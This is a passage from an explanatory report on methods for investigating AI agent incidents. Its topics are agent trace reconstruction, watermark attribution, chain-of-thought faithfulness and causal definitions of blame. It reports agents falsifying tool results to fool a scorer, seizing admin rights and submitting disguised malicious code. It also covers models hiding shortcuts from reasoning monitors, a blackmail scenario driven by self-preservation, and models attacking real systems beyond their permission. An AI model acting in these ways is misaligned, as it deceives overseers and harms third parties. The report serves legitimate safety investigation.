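| About 285 (OpenAI's repeat) | About 300 about the attack | 25% traced to a writer | 20% to 30% |
| About 1,300 | 100 on any subject | 99 tied to an agent | 94.6% to 99.8% |
| About 1,300 | 100 on any subject | 93 traced to the exact action | 86% to 97% |

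The first result was rough, but it showed that most of the attack was missing from the traces, since even the upper end of the interval is below half. The difference between 3 and 6 also shows that a failed search does not prove that a trace is absent, because the searcher may have overlooked it.

METR concludes from the last test that the agents in the larger set wrote "well over 95%" of the relevant messages, and that the traces contain a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. Both conclusions are reasonable, though the sample alone doesn't quite rule out a figure just under 95% for the first. A separate calculation based on the timing of resets suggested that the resets erased 3–4% of what the agents did after discovering the board, which is consistent with the second conclusion.

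The test samples messages rather than agents, so an agent that posted a thousand times is far more likely to appear in the sample than one that posted twice, and an agent that only read the board cannot appear at all. The test also doesn't cover messages that agents exchanged elsewhere. OpenAI estimated that the board carried at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages that passed through the same software system. METR found this estimate plausible but did not check it carefully. METR also found agents sharing files on outside services.

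The larger set of traces changed the findings as well as the error bars. The investigators didn't learn until their third visit that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own traces.

### Testing whether anyone altered the record

At least 96 of the traces, roughly 7%, contained tool results that an agent had falsified to mislead an automated scorer. The agents wrongly believed that such a scorer would read their traces. The cases that METR found were small experiments and easy to spot once someone looked. In one, a command that should have printed one word returned another.

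Investigators can look for this kind of mismatch in any trace by comparing each result with what the command should have produced and checking whether its effects appear elsewhere. For example, if the refund log shows a successful payment, the money should have left the account. METR used a language model to search all the traces for signs of falsification, but it missed at least one case that the investigators already knew about, so the real share is probably somewhat higher than 7%.

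Signing or chaining the log entries would not have prevented this, because these tool results were already false when they entered the log. An independent record of what the tool did would be more useful.

OpenAI kept the real traces out of the agents' reach, which helped with reconstruction. Agents often edited log files they found inside their containers, but these edits did not affect the traces METR received, which a separate mechanism had recorded. METR found no case in which an agent changed earlier entries in its real trace.

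METR can't rule out that a more skilful falsification escaped notice, since a perfect one would leave no evidence. Its main argument against this is that small, obvious tests are so far from large, invisible changes that, if agents had progressed to the latter, investigators would expect to see some cases in between. I find this persuasive for a group of agents that shared their methods on a board, where progress tended to leave a record, but the argument would be weaker for a single agent working alone.

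The copy of the board raises a similar doubt. The investigators saw agents try to delete or edit messages, apparently without success. But agents had gained administrator rights over the underlying system by 19 July, and OpenAI made the copy on 20 July. METR had no traces from those last days and did not check what happened then. A copy made on 13 July would have left less doubt.

### The investigators' own analysts

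Nobody could have read all this material in six days, so the investigators gave most of the work to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators read selected passages and checked what they could.

These analysts made mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of traces. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One analyst's description of an agent submitting malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent-sounding label did not make clear that this was deceptive.

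METR used instances of GPT-5.6 Sol as analysts, but about 5% of the agents in the attack were instances of the same model. METR saw no sign that its analysts lied, but it doubts that it would have noticed if they had. An investigator who has the choice should probably use a model that took no part in the events.

These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. When the investigators traced a message to a specific action, anyone with access can open the trace at that point and check. A finding that agents "rarely" reasoned about evading humans depends on the analysts having read everything properly, so it deserves less confidence.

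### When only the final text survives

Sometimes there is no trace. When someone copies an agent system's answer into an email or a report, the agents' names and the boundaries between their contributions are lost. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes *implicit execution tracing*, which hides a statistical signal in each agent's choice of words so that an auditor can later work out from the text alone which agent wrote each part.

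The signal is added while the model generates text. Before a language model produces a token, it scores every token in its vocabulary, and a higher score makes a token more likely. Each agent has its own secret key. The key and the preceding text determine which scores are slightly raised and which are slightly lowered. The pattern changes from one position to the next and looks random to anyone without the key.

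The auditor holds a register of all the keys. For each token in the text and each agent, the auditor calculates how well the token fits that agent's pattern. One token reveals almost nothing, so the method averages the fit over a sliding window:

f(t, a) = (1/w) × [x(t, a) + x(t+1, a) + … + x(t+w−1, a)]

Here x(j, a) is the fit of token j to agent a's pattern, and w is the window length, which was 64 tokens in the main experiments. The average should be close to zero for an agent that did not write the passage.

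A simplified example with made-up numbers shows why window length matters. Suppose an agent's key marks half of the vocabulary as favoured at each position, and the agent picks a favoured token 60% of the time instead of 50%. In 64 tokens, we would expect about 38 favoured tokens under the right key and 32 under a wrong one, with random variation of about 4 either way, so the evidence is suggestive but far from certain. In 256 tokens, the expected counts are about 154 and 128, with variation of about 8, which separates the keys much more clearly. But a longer window is more likely to include text by several agents. In tests with four agents in a chain, accuracy was highest with 64-token windows and lower with shorter or longer ones.

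Next, the auditor has to find where one agent's text ends and another's begins, using a form of *change-point detection*. At each position, the method measures the best-fitting agent's lead over the runner-up and keeps a running total of how far this lead is above or below its average for the segment. The most likely boundary is where the total is furthest from zero, and the method accepts it if that distance exceeds a set threshold. The method then repeats the search on the rest of the text and assigns each segment to the agent that dominates it.

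Nian and colleagues tested this on conversations between four, five or six agents, with 484 samples for each arrangement. They also removed all the agents' names from Who&When, the older benchmark of failed runs from the previous section, to test whether the recovered names would help find the agent at fault.

| Measure | What it counts | With tracing | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token attribution | Share of tokens assigned to the right agent | 0.818–0.867 | 0.19–0.32 for language models guessing from the text |
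| Segment overlap | Overlap between each agent's real and recovered text | 0.814–0.843 | 0.11–0.19 for the same models |
| Order of segments | Similarity between the real and recovered sequence of handovers (1 is identical) | 0.912–0.949 | 0.78–0.83 for the best other method |
| Agent at fault | Share of failed runs in which a model then named the right agent | 21.5–24.5% | 0–4.2% without tracing; 33–54% with the names intact |

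The comparison with guessing makes the method look better than it is. Nian and colleagues also adapted two existing text watermarks by giving each agent its own key, and the better one attributed 79–84% of tokens correctly. Implicit execution tracing improved on that by only 2 to 7 percentage points, depending on the number and arrangement of agents, though its advantage was larger in recovering the order of segments.

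The last row of the table measures how well a language model could name the agent responsible for the failure after reading the restored trace, not how much text the method attributed correctly. Without tracing, the score was bound to be near zero because the text no longer contained any names. A more informative comparison is with intact names, where the model's score was not very high but still about twice what it achieved with the restored trace. The model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small one from 2024, so a current model might do better in every condition. It found the faulty step even less often, 4–15% of the time with tracing and 3–10% without.

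The signal survives some editing. When Nian and colleagues translated the text into French and back, token accuracy fell by about 2%, and with Chinese it fell by about 5%. They gave the method the true boundaries in this test, so accuracy might fall more with the full procedure. Heavier rewriting weakens the signal further, and they did not test deliberate attempts to remove or forge it. They found no significant loss of quality on two sets of mathematics problems, but 100 problems per set are too few to rule out a modest loss.

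The method only works if it is set up before an incident, because every agent has to add its signal while it writes. Whoever runs the agents therefore needs control over how their models choose tokens.

The method recovers the order in which the agents' passages appear in the final text. Even a perfect result would not reveal the true communication graph, which shows which agents sent information to which. Two agents with neighbouring passages may never have exchanged a message, and an agent that shaped the whole answer may have no passage in it. Suppose the refund system sends the customer an email explaining the decision. If the email includes the reader's summary word for word, an auditor could attribute the false statement about eligibility to the reader. But if the planner had restated the summary in its own words, the statement would carry the planner's signal instead. The checker's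 approval would leave no signal because it added no text to the email.

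## Whether recorded reasoning shows why a component acted

Once investigators know which component wrote what, they usually want to know why it made its decision. For a language model, the obvious evidence is its chain of thought. Suppose the planner in the refund run wrote, "The summary shows an eligible order. The customer has waited two weeks. I will propose a refund." The text gives two reasons, but the proposal may have depended on both, on only one, or on something the text leaves out.

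The text is more than a commentary, though. Each token that a model writes depends on the ones before it, so the reasoning becomes part of the input to the action. The faulty summary could therefore affect the proposal by two routes:

summary → chain of thought → proposal

summary → proposal

The summary can influence the proposal directly because it is still in the planner's prompt when the planner writes the proposal. Researchers call a chain of thought *faithful* to the extent that the reasons it gives are the ones the decision depended on.

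### What the text can leave out

Training can make a model stop mentioning something it still does. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also reached the written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while features of solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those features track the number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

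Anyone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the rate of mentions stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the pressure caused the change. The result comes from one small run, so the effect may differ in size in other models.

A model may also need to write down less of its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

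Even when a model writes its full reasoning, the provider may withhold it or share only a summary. A summary can leave out the one expression of doubt that mattered, and the investigator cannot resume the model from a summary to see what it would have done next.

### Testing a stated reason

The simplest causal test is to damage the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, inserted five kinds of flaw into the mathematical reasoning of 13 models. Calculation errors reduced the accuracy of small models by 50–60% and that of larger models by much less. Superfluous steps reduced the accuracy of even the smallest models by no more than 6%.

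So the written steps can affect the answer. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the damaged sentence or noticed the error and corrected it. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) found that reasoning models mostly withstand such changes, but that the changes significantly affect how efficiently they reason. This suggests that the models respond to the damaged text even when they reach the same answer.

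*Resampling* avoids the need to write a flawed sentence by hand. It means drawing a component's decision again from the same model and the same input. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, applied it to single sentences of a chain of thought. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a sentence. Keep the prompt and all the reasoning before it, and delete the sentence and everything after it.
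2. Let the model write a new sentence and continue to its final answer. Repeat this 100 times.
3. Keep only the continuations whose new sentence differs in meaning from the original.
4. Put the original sentence back and let the model continue from there, again 100 times.
5. Compare the answers in the two groups.

For a decision with two possible results, the comparison can be a simple difference:

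effect of the sentence = P(decision, original sentence kept) − P(decision, different sentence)

Mathematics problems can have many possible answers, so Bogdan and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead. It is zero when the two groups have the same distribution of answers and grows as the distributions differ more.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the planner proposes a refund in 91 of 100 continuations with its sentence about the two-week wait and in 88 of 100 with a different sentence. The difference is 3 percentage points, but random variation alone would typically produce one of about 4. The test gives no reason to think that the wait mattered, although the planner mentioned it.

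Bogdan and colleagues found that a few sentences had much more influence than the rest. These tended to set a plan or reconsider an earlier step rather than carry out a calculation. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It was on course to answer 20, counting four binary digits for each of the five hexadecimal ones. Then it wrote that it could convert the number to decimal first, and this led it to the correct answer, 19. The later arithmetic also mattered, but the choice of method had already made the correct answer likely.

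### When the model repeats itself

The planner's other reason, that the summary shows an eligible order, is harder to test. If we delete the sentence stating it, the planner still has the summary in its prompt and will probably state the same reason again soon after. The rate of proposals would then barely change, even if the decision depended entirely on the summary.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) dealt with this problem in *Thought Branches* by resampling any sentence in which the deleted content reappeared. They call the number of times they had to do this *resilience*. Important planning statements tended to come back repeatedly, but removing them permanently had a large effect.

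They also examined a stated reason in a fictional scenario where a model that handles a company's email learns that it is about to be replaced and finds material it could use for blackmail. Its reasoning sometimes mentions self-preservation. Resampling showed that these sentences had only a small effect on whether the model blackmailed anyone, so an investigator who quoted them as the motive would probably have been wrong.

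Macar and colleagues also studied influences that a model's reasoning never mentions. They gave a model questions with a hint that pointed to a particular answer. They then placed part of the resulting reasoning after a prompt without the hint and let the model continue. The hint still influenced the answer, and its influence built up gradually over the reasoning. In such a case, an investigator may be unable to trace the answer to any single sentence.

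Macar and colleagues also compared resampling with inserting sentences that the model had not written. In decision-making tasks, the inserted sentences had small and unstable effects. Drawing many continuations and selecting those with the desired content is therefore safer, though it requires much more computation if the model rarely writes that content.

Both studies used models that the researchers could start partway through a chain of reasoning. Providers that hide the reasoning generally don't allow this, so an outsider may only be able to change the prompt or the tool results.

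### Did the models act because they thought they were in a simulation?

Anthropic had to answer this question about several of its own models. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during hacking exercises. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

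In July, Anthropic reported that the models apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. The main evidence was that, in their reasoning, the models kept referring to the internet as simulated. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on the models' own statements.

The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5. To test whether the model could recognise the evidence, Anthropic first showed each tool result from the run, without the surrounding context, to separate instances of the same model. They judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. In its reasoning during the run, the model had clearly identified only three results, about 1%, as signs of a real system. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the other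 27%. Asking directly probably elicits more judgements than a model would make unprompted, but that doesn't explain why the model so often reached the opposite conclusion during the run.

This shows that the stated belief was poorly founded, but a model can still act on such a belief. To find out whether it did, Anthropic edited the transcripts, resampled from the edited point and measured how the model's behavior changed. It applied the same method to an internal research model and to Claude Opus 4.7. Another Claude model simulated the tools in the longer resamples.

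| Model | What Anthropic changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, before it committed to its plan | Added evidence that the internet was real | The reasoning said the target might be real in 88% of resamples instead of about 11%; the model acted outside the exercise in about 45% either way |
| Mythos 5 | Added a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet | The model never continued by its original route, but in 22% of resamples it looked for a simulated alternative |
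| Internal research model | Began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real | It stopped in 100% of resamples, compared with 5.5% without any edit |
| Internal research model | Began its reasoning with a statement that the internet was simulated | It stopped in 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the target was an established business | It acted against the target in about 67% of resamples, compared with 69% without any edit |
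| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice on the target system that access was not permitted | It acted in about 23%, almost always only by reading data |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a note from the operator prohibiting access | It acted in 0% |

For Mythos 5, the edits changed what the model wrote about the target without clearly changing what it did, so its conduct at that point did not depend on how real its reasoning said the target was. But the explicit line did stop the original plan, so whether the target was real still mattered. One explanation for both results is that the model carried on as long as a simulation remained possible.

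Another possible explanation is that the most recent text has the most influence. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of the exercise's limits immediately before a harmful action, Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays. When three of the model's own turns came between the reminder and the action, it stopped in 40%. The explicit line may have worked partly because it appeared in the latest tool result.

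In the internal research model, a statement about reality inserted at the start of the reasoning determined the outcome. The insertion itself may account for some of this effect, since a neutral statement also raised the stopping rate, from 5.5% to 14%, but the difference between 14% and 100% is too large to explain this way. The result for the statement that the internet was simulated is less informative, because the model already stopped so rarely that the rate could hardly fall.

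The clearest example of reasoning that usually left out an important factor comes from Opus 4.7. The model wrote that it was dealing with a real company, and more evidence of this did not change its conduct. It questioned whether it had permission in only 1.5% of re-runs, yet information about permission changed its conduct more than anything else Anthropic tried. Someone who had read only the chain of thought would have had little reason to test the effect of permission.

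Anthropic also interrupted the runs to question the models, and the answers depended on the wording and the setting. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when the question was presented as a private note that the operators would not read. When it acknowledged some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it retracted the acknowledgment in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

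Anthropic says it trusts the chain of thought and the model's answers to questions most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them, and is less certain about resampling. That caution is reasonable, because an edited transcript can't perfectly reproduce the original conditions, and if the earlier part already contains misconduct, the model may simply continue it. But comparing edited and unedited runs gives more direct evidence of whether a stated belief explains an action than another statement from the model does. The comparison also depends less on the accuracy of the language models Anthropic used to classify the results, since any constant bias would affect both groups.

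### Telling the model that the target was real

In a separate incident in July 2026, Mythos 5 attacked an open-source software project during a test by AISI. When AISI published its *Incident Report* in August, it could not yet say how far the model had believed it was in a fictional scenario. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, using *replays*, which restore a run to a chosen step and run it forward again.

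Long runs contain more text than a model can take in at once, so the surrounding software periodically replaces the history with a summary. Järviniemi and colleagues had the model write such a summary just before the key action, then added up to 16 pieces of information to it. These suggested or stated that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was real. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with simulated tool results, and recorded whether it went on with the attack. Separately, they gave it the same edited summary and asked whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the task.

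The answers changed as expected. After about four edits on average, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would cause harm and was out of scope. But it still continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 edits.

When Järviniemi and colleagues also added a section telling the model not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%, but even 31% is far below the rate without the prohibition. Like Opus 4.7, the model responded much more to a statement about what it was allowed to do than to information about whom it would affect.

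The replays also show why a model's later answers are weak evidence of its reasons. Given the same information, the same model condemned the action when asked about it but took it when working on the task. If an investigator had only asked Mythos 5 whether it would attack a real person, the answer would have suggested that a mistaken belief caused the attack, but correcting that belief would not have prevented it.

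Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in conditions where they said attacking would cause real harm. This result depends partly on the question asked. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a mismatch between answers and conduct in just three models.

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the quality of the models' arguments. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants. But a human who uses such assistants would have the same file, so it does not favour either conclusion. The researchers listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument, and all supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. If the errors were random, some should have supported the opposite view. The researchers conclude that the model probably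 engaged in "motivated reasoning", in which the wish to complete the task shapes how it interprets the evidence, though they describe their evidence for the underlying cause as indirect.

The environment in the replays really was simulated, and if a model recognises this without writing it down, an edit stating that the target is real may not convince it. This weakness is hard to remove. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it recognised simulations too often. They believe the problem did not undermine their main findings on Mythos 5, but they base this largely on that model's chain of thought, whose reliability is itself in question.

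The results from the edited summaries seem to conflict with Anthropic's result, where one explicit line about the real internet stopped the original plan. The two experiments used different tasks, so they are not directly comparable. The position of the information may also matter. Anthropic put its line in the latest tool result, while Järviniemi and colleagues put theirs in a summary of earlier work. Anthropic's reminders also lost much of their effect within a few turns.

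Järviniemi and colleagues had the full, unsummarised chain of thought and say they could not have understood the incident without it. It gave them the hypothesis that the model thought its target was simulated, which they could then test. But a chain of thought can mislead a reader who relies on it alone. Anthropic found that new monitors designed to read the chain of thought would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning persuaded them that nothing real was at stake.

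### What activations add

A model's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, can contain information that never appears in its output. An investigator with access to them can use them to check a stated reason, instead of relying only on more text from the same model.

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that reads one property from the activations. To build one for the planner, we would collect many cases in which we know whether the order was eligible, record the activations h at a chosen layer, and fit weights w and a constant b so that

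P(order is eligible) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

matches the known cases as closely as possible. If the probe then indicates "not eligible" in the refund run while the planner writes that the order qualifies, the planner's text may not reflect all the information it had. But a successful probe shows only that the information is present. The planner may not have used it, and the probe may have learned something that merely goes along with eligibility, such as the length of the summary.

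*Activation patching* tests whether the model used it. We run the planner once with the wrong summary and once with a right one, and save the activations from both runs. Then we repeat the run with the wrong summary, but replace the activations at one layer and one position in the text with those from the run with the right summary. This is an intervention inside a component.

Suppose that patching the activations at the word "eligible" lowers the planner's probability of proposing a refund from 0.9 to 0.3. With a right summary it would be 0.1, so the patch accounts for this share of the total difference:

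(0.9 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75

We can trace the route by which the summary affected the proposal by repeating this at other layers and positions, including those in the chain of thought. If patches in the reasoning text have no effect while patches in the prompt do, the written reasons probably had little effect on the proposal. A small effect at one position is not conclusive, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere. Mixing activations from two runs can also put the model into a state that never occurs normally, so we need to check a large effect with other pairs of runs.

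Anthropic used tools that read activations without changing them, including the natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into written descriptions. Mythos 5 explicitly referred to its environment as simulated in 234 actions, but in 44 of them (19%) the descriptions indicated that the environment was real. This fits with the model being less certain internally than its statements suggested. But these tools can produce false information, and Anthropic calls the evidence only weakly suggestive. Since nobody changed the activations, the result also can't show whether any hidden doubt affected what the model did.

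Outside investigators usually cannot probe or patch closed models. Both methods require the model's weights, or at least software that exposes and alters its activations during a run, but the usual commercial interface returns only text. Developers guard the weights because they are valuable and because anyone who copied them could remove the safeguards. An investigator could instead run the same prompts on an openly available model and patch that, but the results would show how that model handles the summary, and the planner may handle it differently.

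## When an action counts as a cause

An investigator who knows what information the planner had and why it proposed the refund still has to decide whether the proposal caused the payment. The answer can depend on how the investigator defines a cause.

### The but-for test

Courts usually start with the *but-for test*, under which an action caused an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without it. To apply it to a run, we need a structural causal model of the system and the values of the inputs and noise terms in that run. Let X be a set of actions, x what the components actually did, and φ the outcome. Then X = x is a but-for cause of φ if three conditions hold:

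1. X = x and φ both occurred.
2. For some alternative x′, [X ← x′] ¬φ. In words, setting the actions in X to x′ in this same run prevents φ.
3. No smaller set of actions taken from X meets conditions 1 and 2.

Condition 3 excludes irrelevant actions. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, points out that without such a condition, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

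The but-for test works poorly when two components each do enough to bring about the outcome. Suppose the shop adds a second checker to the refund system, and one approval is enough to release the money. Both checkers approve an undue refund. If either had rejected it, the other's approval would still have released the money, so neither approval is a but-for cause by itself, although the two together are.

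A back-up component causes a different problem. Suppose instead that the system consults a reserve checker only when the main checker rejects a proposal. The main checker approves the refund, so the reserve checker never sees it. If the main checker had rejected the refund, the reserve checker would have approved it, so changing the main checker's ruling would not have prevented the payment. Yet the main checker released the money. Philosophers call this *preemption*. In the standard example, which Halpern also uses, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later.

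### Holding part of the run fixed

The Halpern–Pearl definition deals with preemption by holding part of the run fixed during the test. It has three versions, and the modified one from 2015 is the simplest. X = x is an actual cause of φ if:

1. X = x and φ both occurred.
2. There is a set W of other variables, with actual values w, and an alternative x′ such that [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
3. No smaller set taken from X meets conditions 1 and 2.

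Only condition 2 differs from the but-for test. The *contingency* is the supposition that the variables in W keep their actual values. W, w and x′ together are called the *witness* because they show that X = x is a cause. W can be empty, so any single action that passes the but-for test is also a cause under this definition.

In the example with the reserve checker, let W contain that checker's ruling. The reserve checker did not approve the refund in the actual run, so we hold its ruling at "no approval". If we change the main checker's ruling to a rejection, nobody approves the refund and the system does not pay. The main checker's approval is therefore a cause of the payment.

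The two older versions also allow contingencies that never happened. Under them, each of two simultaneous approvals is a cause by itself, because we may suppose that the other checker had rejected the refund. This can produce strange results. Suppose candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2, and a third candidate, C, gets none. The older versions count the votes for B among the causes of A's victory, because if eight of A's voters had chosen C, A would have led C by only 9 votes to 8, and one B voter switching to C would have produced a tie. The modified version excludes such contingencies. It treats the two simultaneous approvals as one joint cause, and each approval as *part of a cause*.

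The result also depends on which variables the model contains. Suppose the model of the two simultaneous checkers has an extra variable for "paid on the second approval alone", whose actual value is "no". If we hold that variable at "no" and change the first approval to a rejection, no payment is made, so the first approval becomes a cause by itself. Halpern makes this point with a forest fire that has two sufficient causes, and regards the dependence on variables as desirable, since including the mechanism suggests that we care about it. But two investigators who choose different variables can then apply the same definition to the same log and reach different conclusions.

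### What each component knew

*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) takes into account what a component knew when it acted, which neither definition does. Its framework, the *Dec-POMDP* of the title, describes several agents that act over a series of time steps, each seeing only part of the situation. At each step, each agent receives an observation and updates its information state. Its *policy* gives the probability of each action in each information state. All the agents' actions then affect the next state of the world.

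To work out counterfactuals for a single run, Triantafyllou and colleagues write the process as a structural causal model, with a noise term U in each equation:

- State of the world: S(t) = g(S(t−1), A(t−1), U)
- Observations: O(t) = g(S(t), U)
- Information state of agent i: I(i, t) = g(I(i, t−1), A(i, t−1), O(i, t), U)
- Action of agent i: A(i, t) = g(I(i, t), U)

Each g is a different function, and each U is a separate noise term. In the refund system, the planner observes the summary. Its information state is the summary plus its instructions, and its action is to propose a refund or decline.

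When we intervene on one action, the other agents keep their policies, so they may react to the change. Triantafyllou and colleagues assume that the noise terms and policies are known, which is rarely true in practice.

### Two poisonings

Triantafyllou and colleagues use two stories to show what goes wrong when a definition ignores these reactions.

In one example, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water and always takes a chance unless the water is already poisoned. The assassin poisons the water at the first chance, leaves it alone at the second, and the victim dies. Changing the first action alone would not save the victim, because the assassin would then use the second chance. We also have to keep the assassin from acting at the second chance. The but-for cause is therefore a pair of actions, poisoning the water at the first chance and not poisoning it at the second.

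Suppose an assassin holds back from poisoning the water only because it is already poisoned, and someone dies of the poison. It is odd to count the assassin's inaction as part of the cause of death. When we test whether the first poisoning was the cause by removing it, we need to prevent the second poisoning that would then occur. The modified Halpern–Pearl definition handles this well. It holds the second action at its actual value, "do not poison", and identifies the first poisoning as the cause.

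It works less well in the other story. A bodyguard has one dose of antidote and can put it in the victim's water or wine. The assassin sees which drink the bodyguard chooses and poisons the other. The bodyguard puts the antidote in the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies.

The assassin's action passes the but-for test, since poison in the water would have been harmless. The bodyguard's action does not, because the assassin would have responded to antidote in the wine by poisoning the water. But the Halpern–Pearl definition lets us hold the assassin's action fixed at "poison the wine". Under that contingency, antidote in the wine would have saved the victim, so the bodyguard's choice is also a cause of the death. Triantafyllou and colleagues object that the bodyguard had no control over the outcome. The contingency has the assassin poison the wine even though the antidote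 is no longer in the water, which was the reason for choosing the wine.

A component of an agent system can be in the same position. If a monitor can inspect only one of two outgoing channels, and an agent trying to leak data can see which one, the agent can use the other, so the monitor's choice doesn't affect whether the data leaks.

### Separating causes from contingencies

Triantafyllou and colleagues turn these objections into two properties that a definition should have:

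- **Counterfactual eligibility.** An action can be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information state at that step in the altered run that the witness describes.
- **Actual cause–witness minimality.** The cause and its contingency must be minimal *together*. If some of their actions are enough to form a cause and a contingency, the larger combination does not count.

The but-for test violates eligibility in the two-chances story, because the assassin would have found unpoisoned water at the second chance. The Halpern–Pearl definition violates minimality in the bodyguard story, because its witness requires both the bodyguard's action and the assassin's, although the assassin's action is a cause without any contingency.

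Their own definition has both properties. In effect, it works as follows:

1. Find a but-for cause, that is, a smallest set of actions that the agents could have changed to avoid the outcome.
2. Make those changes and calculate the altered run.
3. Compare each agent's information state at each changed action with its information state in the actual run. If they are the same, the action belongs to the cause. If they differ, it belongs to the contingency.

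In the story with two chances, the but-for cause contains both of the assassin's actions. At the first chance, the assassin knows the same things in both runs, so the first poisoning belongs to the cause. At the second chance, the assassin would have found clean water instead of poisoned water, so the second action belongs to the contingency. In the bodyguard story, the but-for cause contains only the assassin's action, not the bodyguard's choice.

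| Case | But-for test | Modified Halpern–Pearl | 2022 definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two checkers approve at once, and one approval is enough | Both approvals together | Both approvals together | Both approvals together |
| A reserve checker would have approved | The main checker's approval, together with the reserve checker's non-approval | The main checker's approval | The main checker's approval |
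| The assassin would have used the second chance | The poisoning, together with not poisoning later | The poisoning | The poisoning |
| The assassin sees where the antidote is | The assassin's choice | The assassin's choice and, separately, the bodyguard's choice | The assassin's choice |

The definition needs more evidence than the other two, since an investigator can't compare information states from a log that records only outputs. Language models add another difficulty because their information state is a long text, and almost any earlier change would alter a few words of it. If every such difference counted, almost every action after a change would belong to the contingency. An investigator therefore has to decide which differences matter, as the refund example does by treating summaries only as right or wrong.

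### How often the definitions disagree

Triantafyllou and colleagues compared the definitions on a team version of the card game Goofspiel, in which two agents play against two opponents. Each player starts with cards numbered 1 to N. Every round reveals a prize card, also numbered 1 to N, and each player puts down one card at the same time. The team with the higher total wins points equal to the prize card's number, and the team with more points after N rounds wins the game. The agents follow simple fixed rules, while the opponents choose partly at random. The researchers looked for the causes of the agents' failure to win in 250 games, 50 for each N from 4 to 8. To keep the causes understandable, they allowed at most four actions in a cause and its contingency combined.

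In one example with N = 5, every player matched every prize, and the game ended in a 0–0 draw. Nineteen combinations of a cause and a witness met the new definition. One cause was a single action, an agent playing its 5 for the prize of 5. If it had played its 1 and given up the biggest prize, its team would have won by a point. Few people would call playing the 5 a mistake, so an action can be a cause without being an error.

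When N = 6, the two agents take 12 actions per game. In most of these games, at least 2 of the 12 actions violated eligibility in causes identified by the Halpern–Pearl definition, and at least 3 did in causes identified by the but-for test. Most games also had at least 13 Halpern–Pearl causes, at least 4 of which violated minimality.

Correcting the violations changed the agents' degrees of responsibility. The largest total change in any game was between 50% and 112%, depending on the scoring method, but the typical change may be much smaller. Correcting the minimality violations changed Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility in only one of the 250 games, although that score was the most sensitive to eligibility violations.

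The experiment shows that the choice of definition matters even in a simple game. It can't establish which definition is right, because the violations are of properties that Triantafyllou and colleagues proposed themselves.

### Searching for causes

Even with an agreed definition, finding the causes can take an enormous amount of computation. Halpern proved that deciding whether a single action is a cause under the modified definition is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the model. A large part of the difficulty is the number of sets of other actions that we could hold fixed. There are 2^20, or about a million, such sets with 20 other actions, and about 10^30 with 100.

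*Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) uses a form of *Monte Carlo tree search* to reduce the computation needed to apply the 2022 definition. Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of possible choices and mostly explores the promising branches. In this paper, each path through the tree is a set of changes to the run. The search picks a time step, an agent and an alternative action, then either tests the set or adds another change.

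A set of changes scores well if it avoids the outcome and gives an agent a high degree of responsibility. The score can also include how close the altered run came to a different outcome. Later attempts favour branches with high average scores but also try rarely visited ones. Once a set works, the search skips larger sets that contain it, because they can't be minimal.

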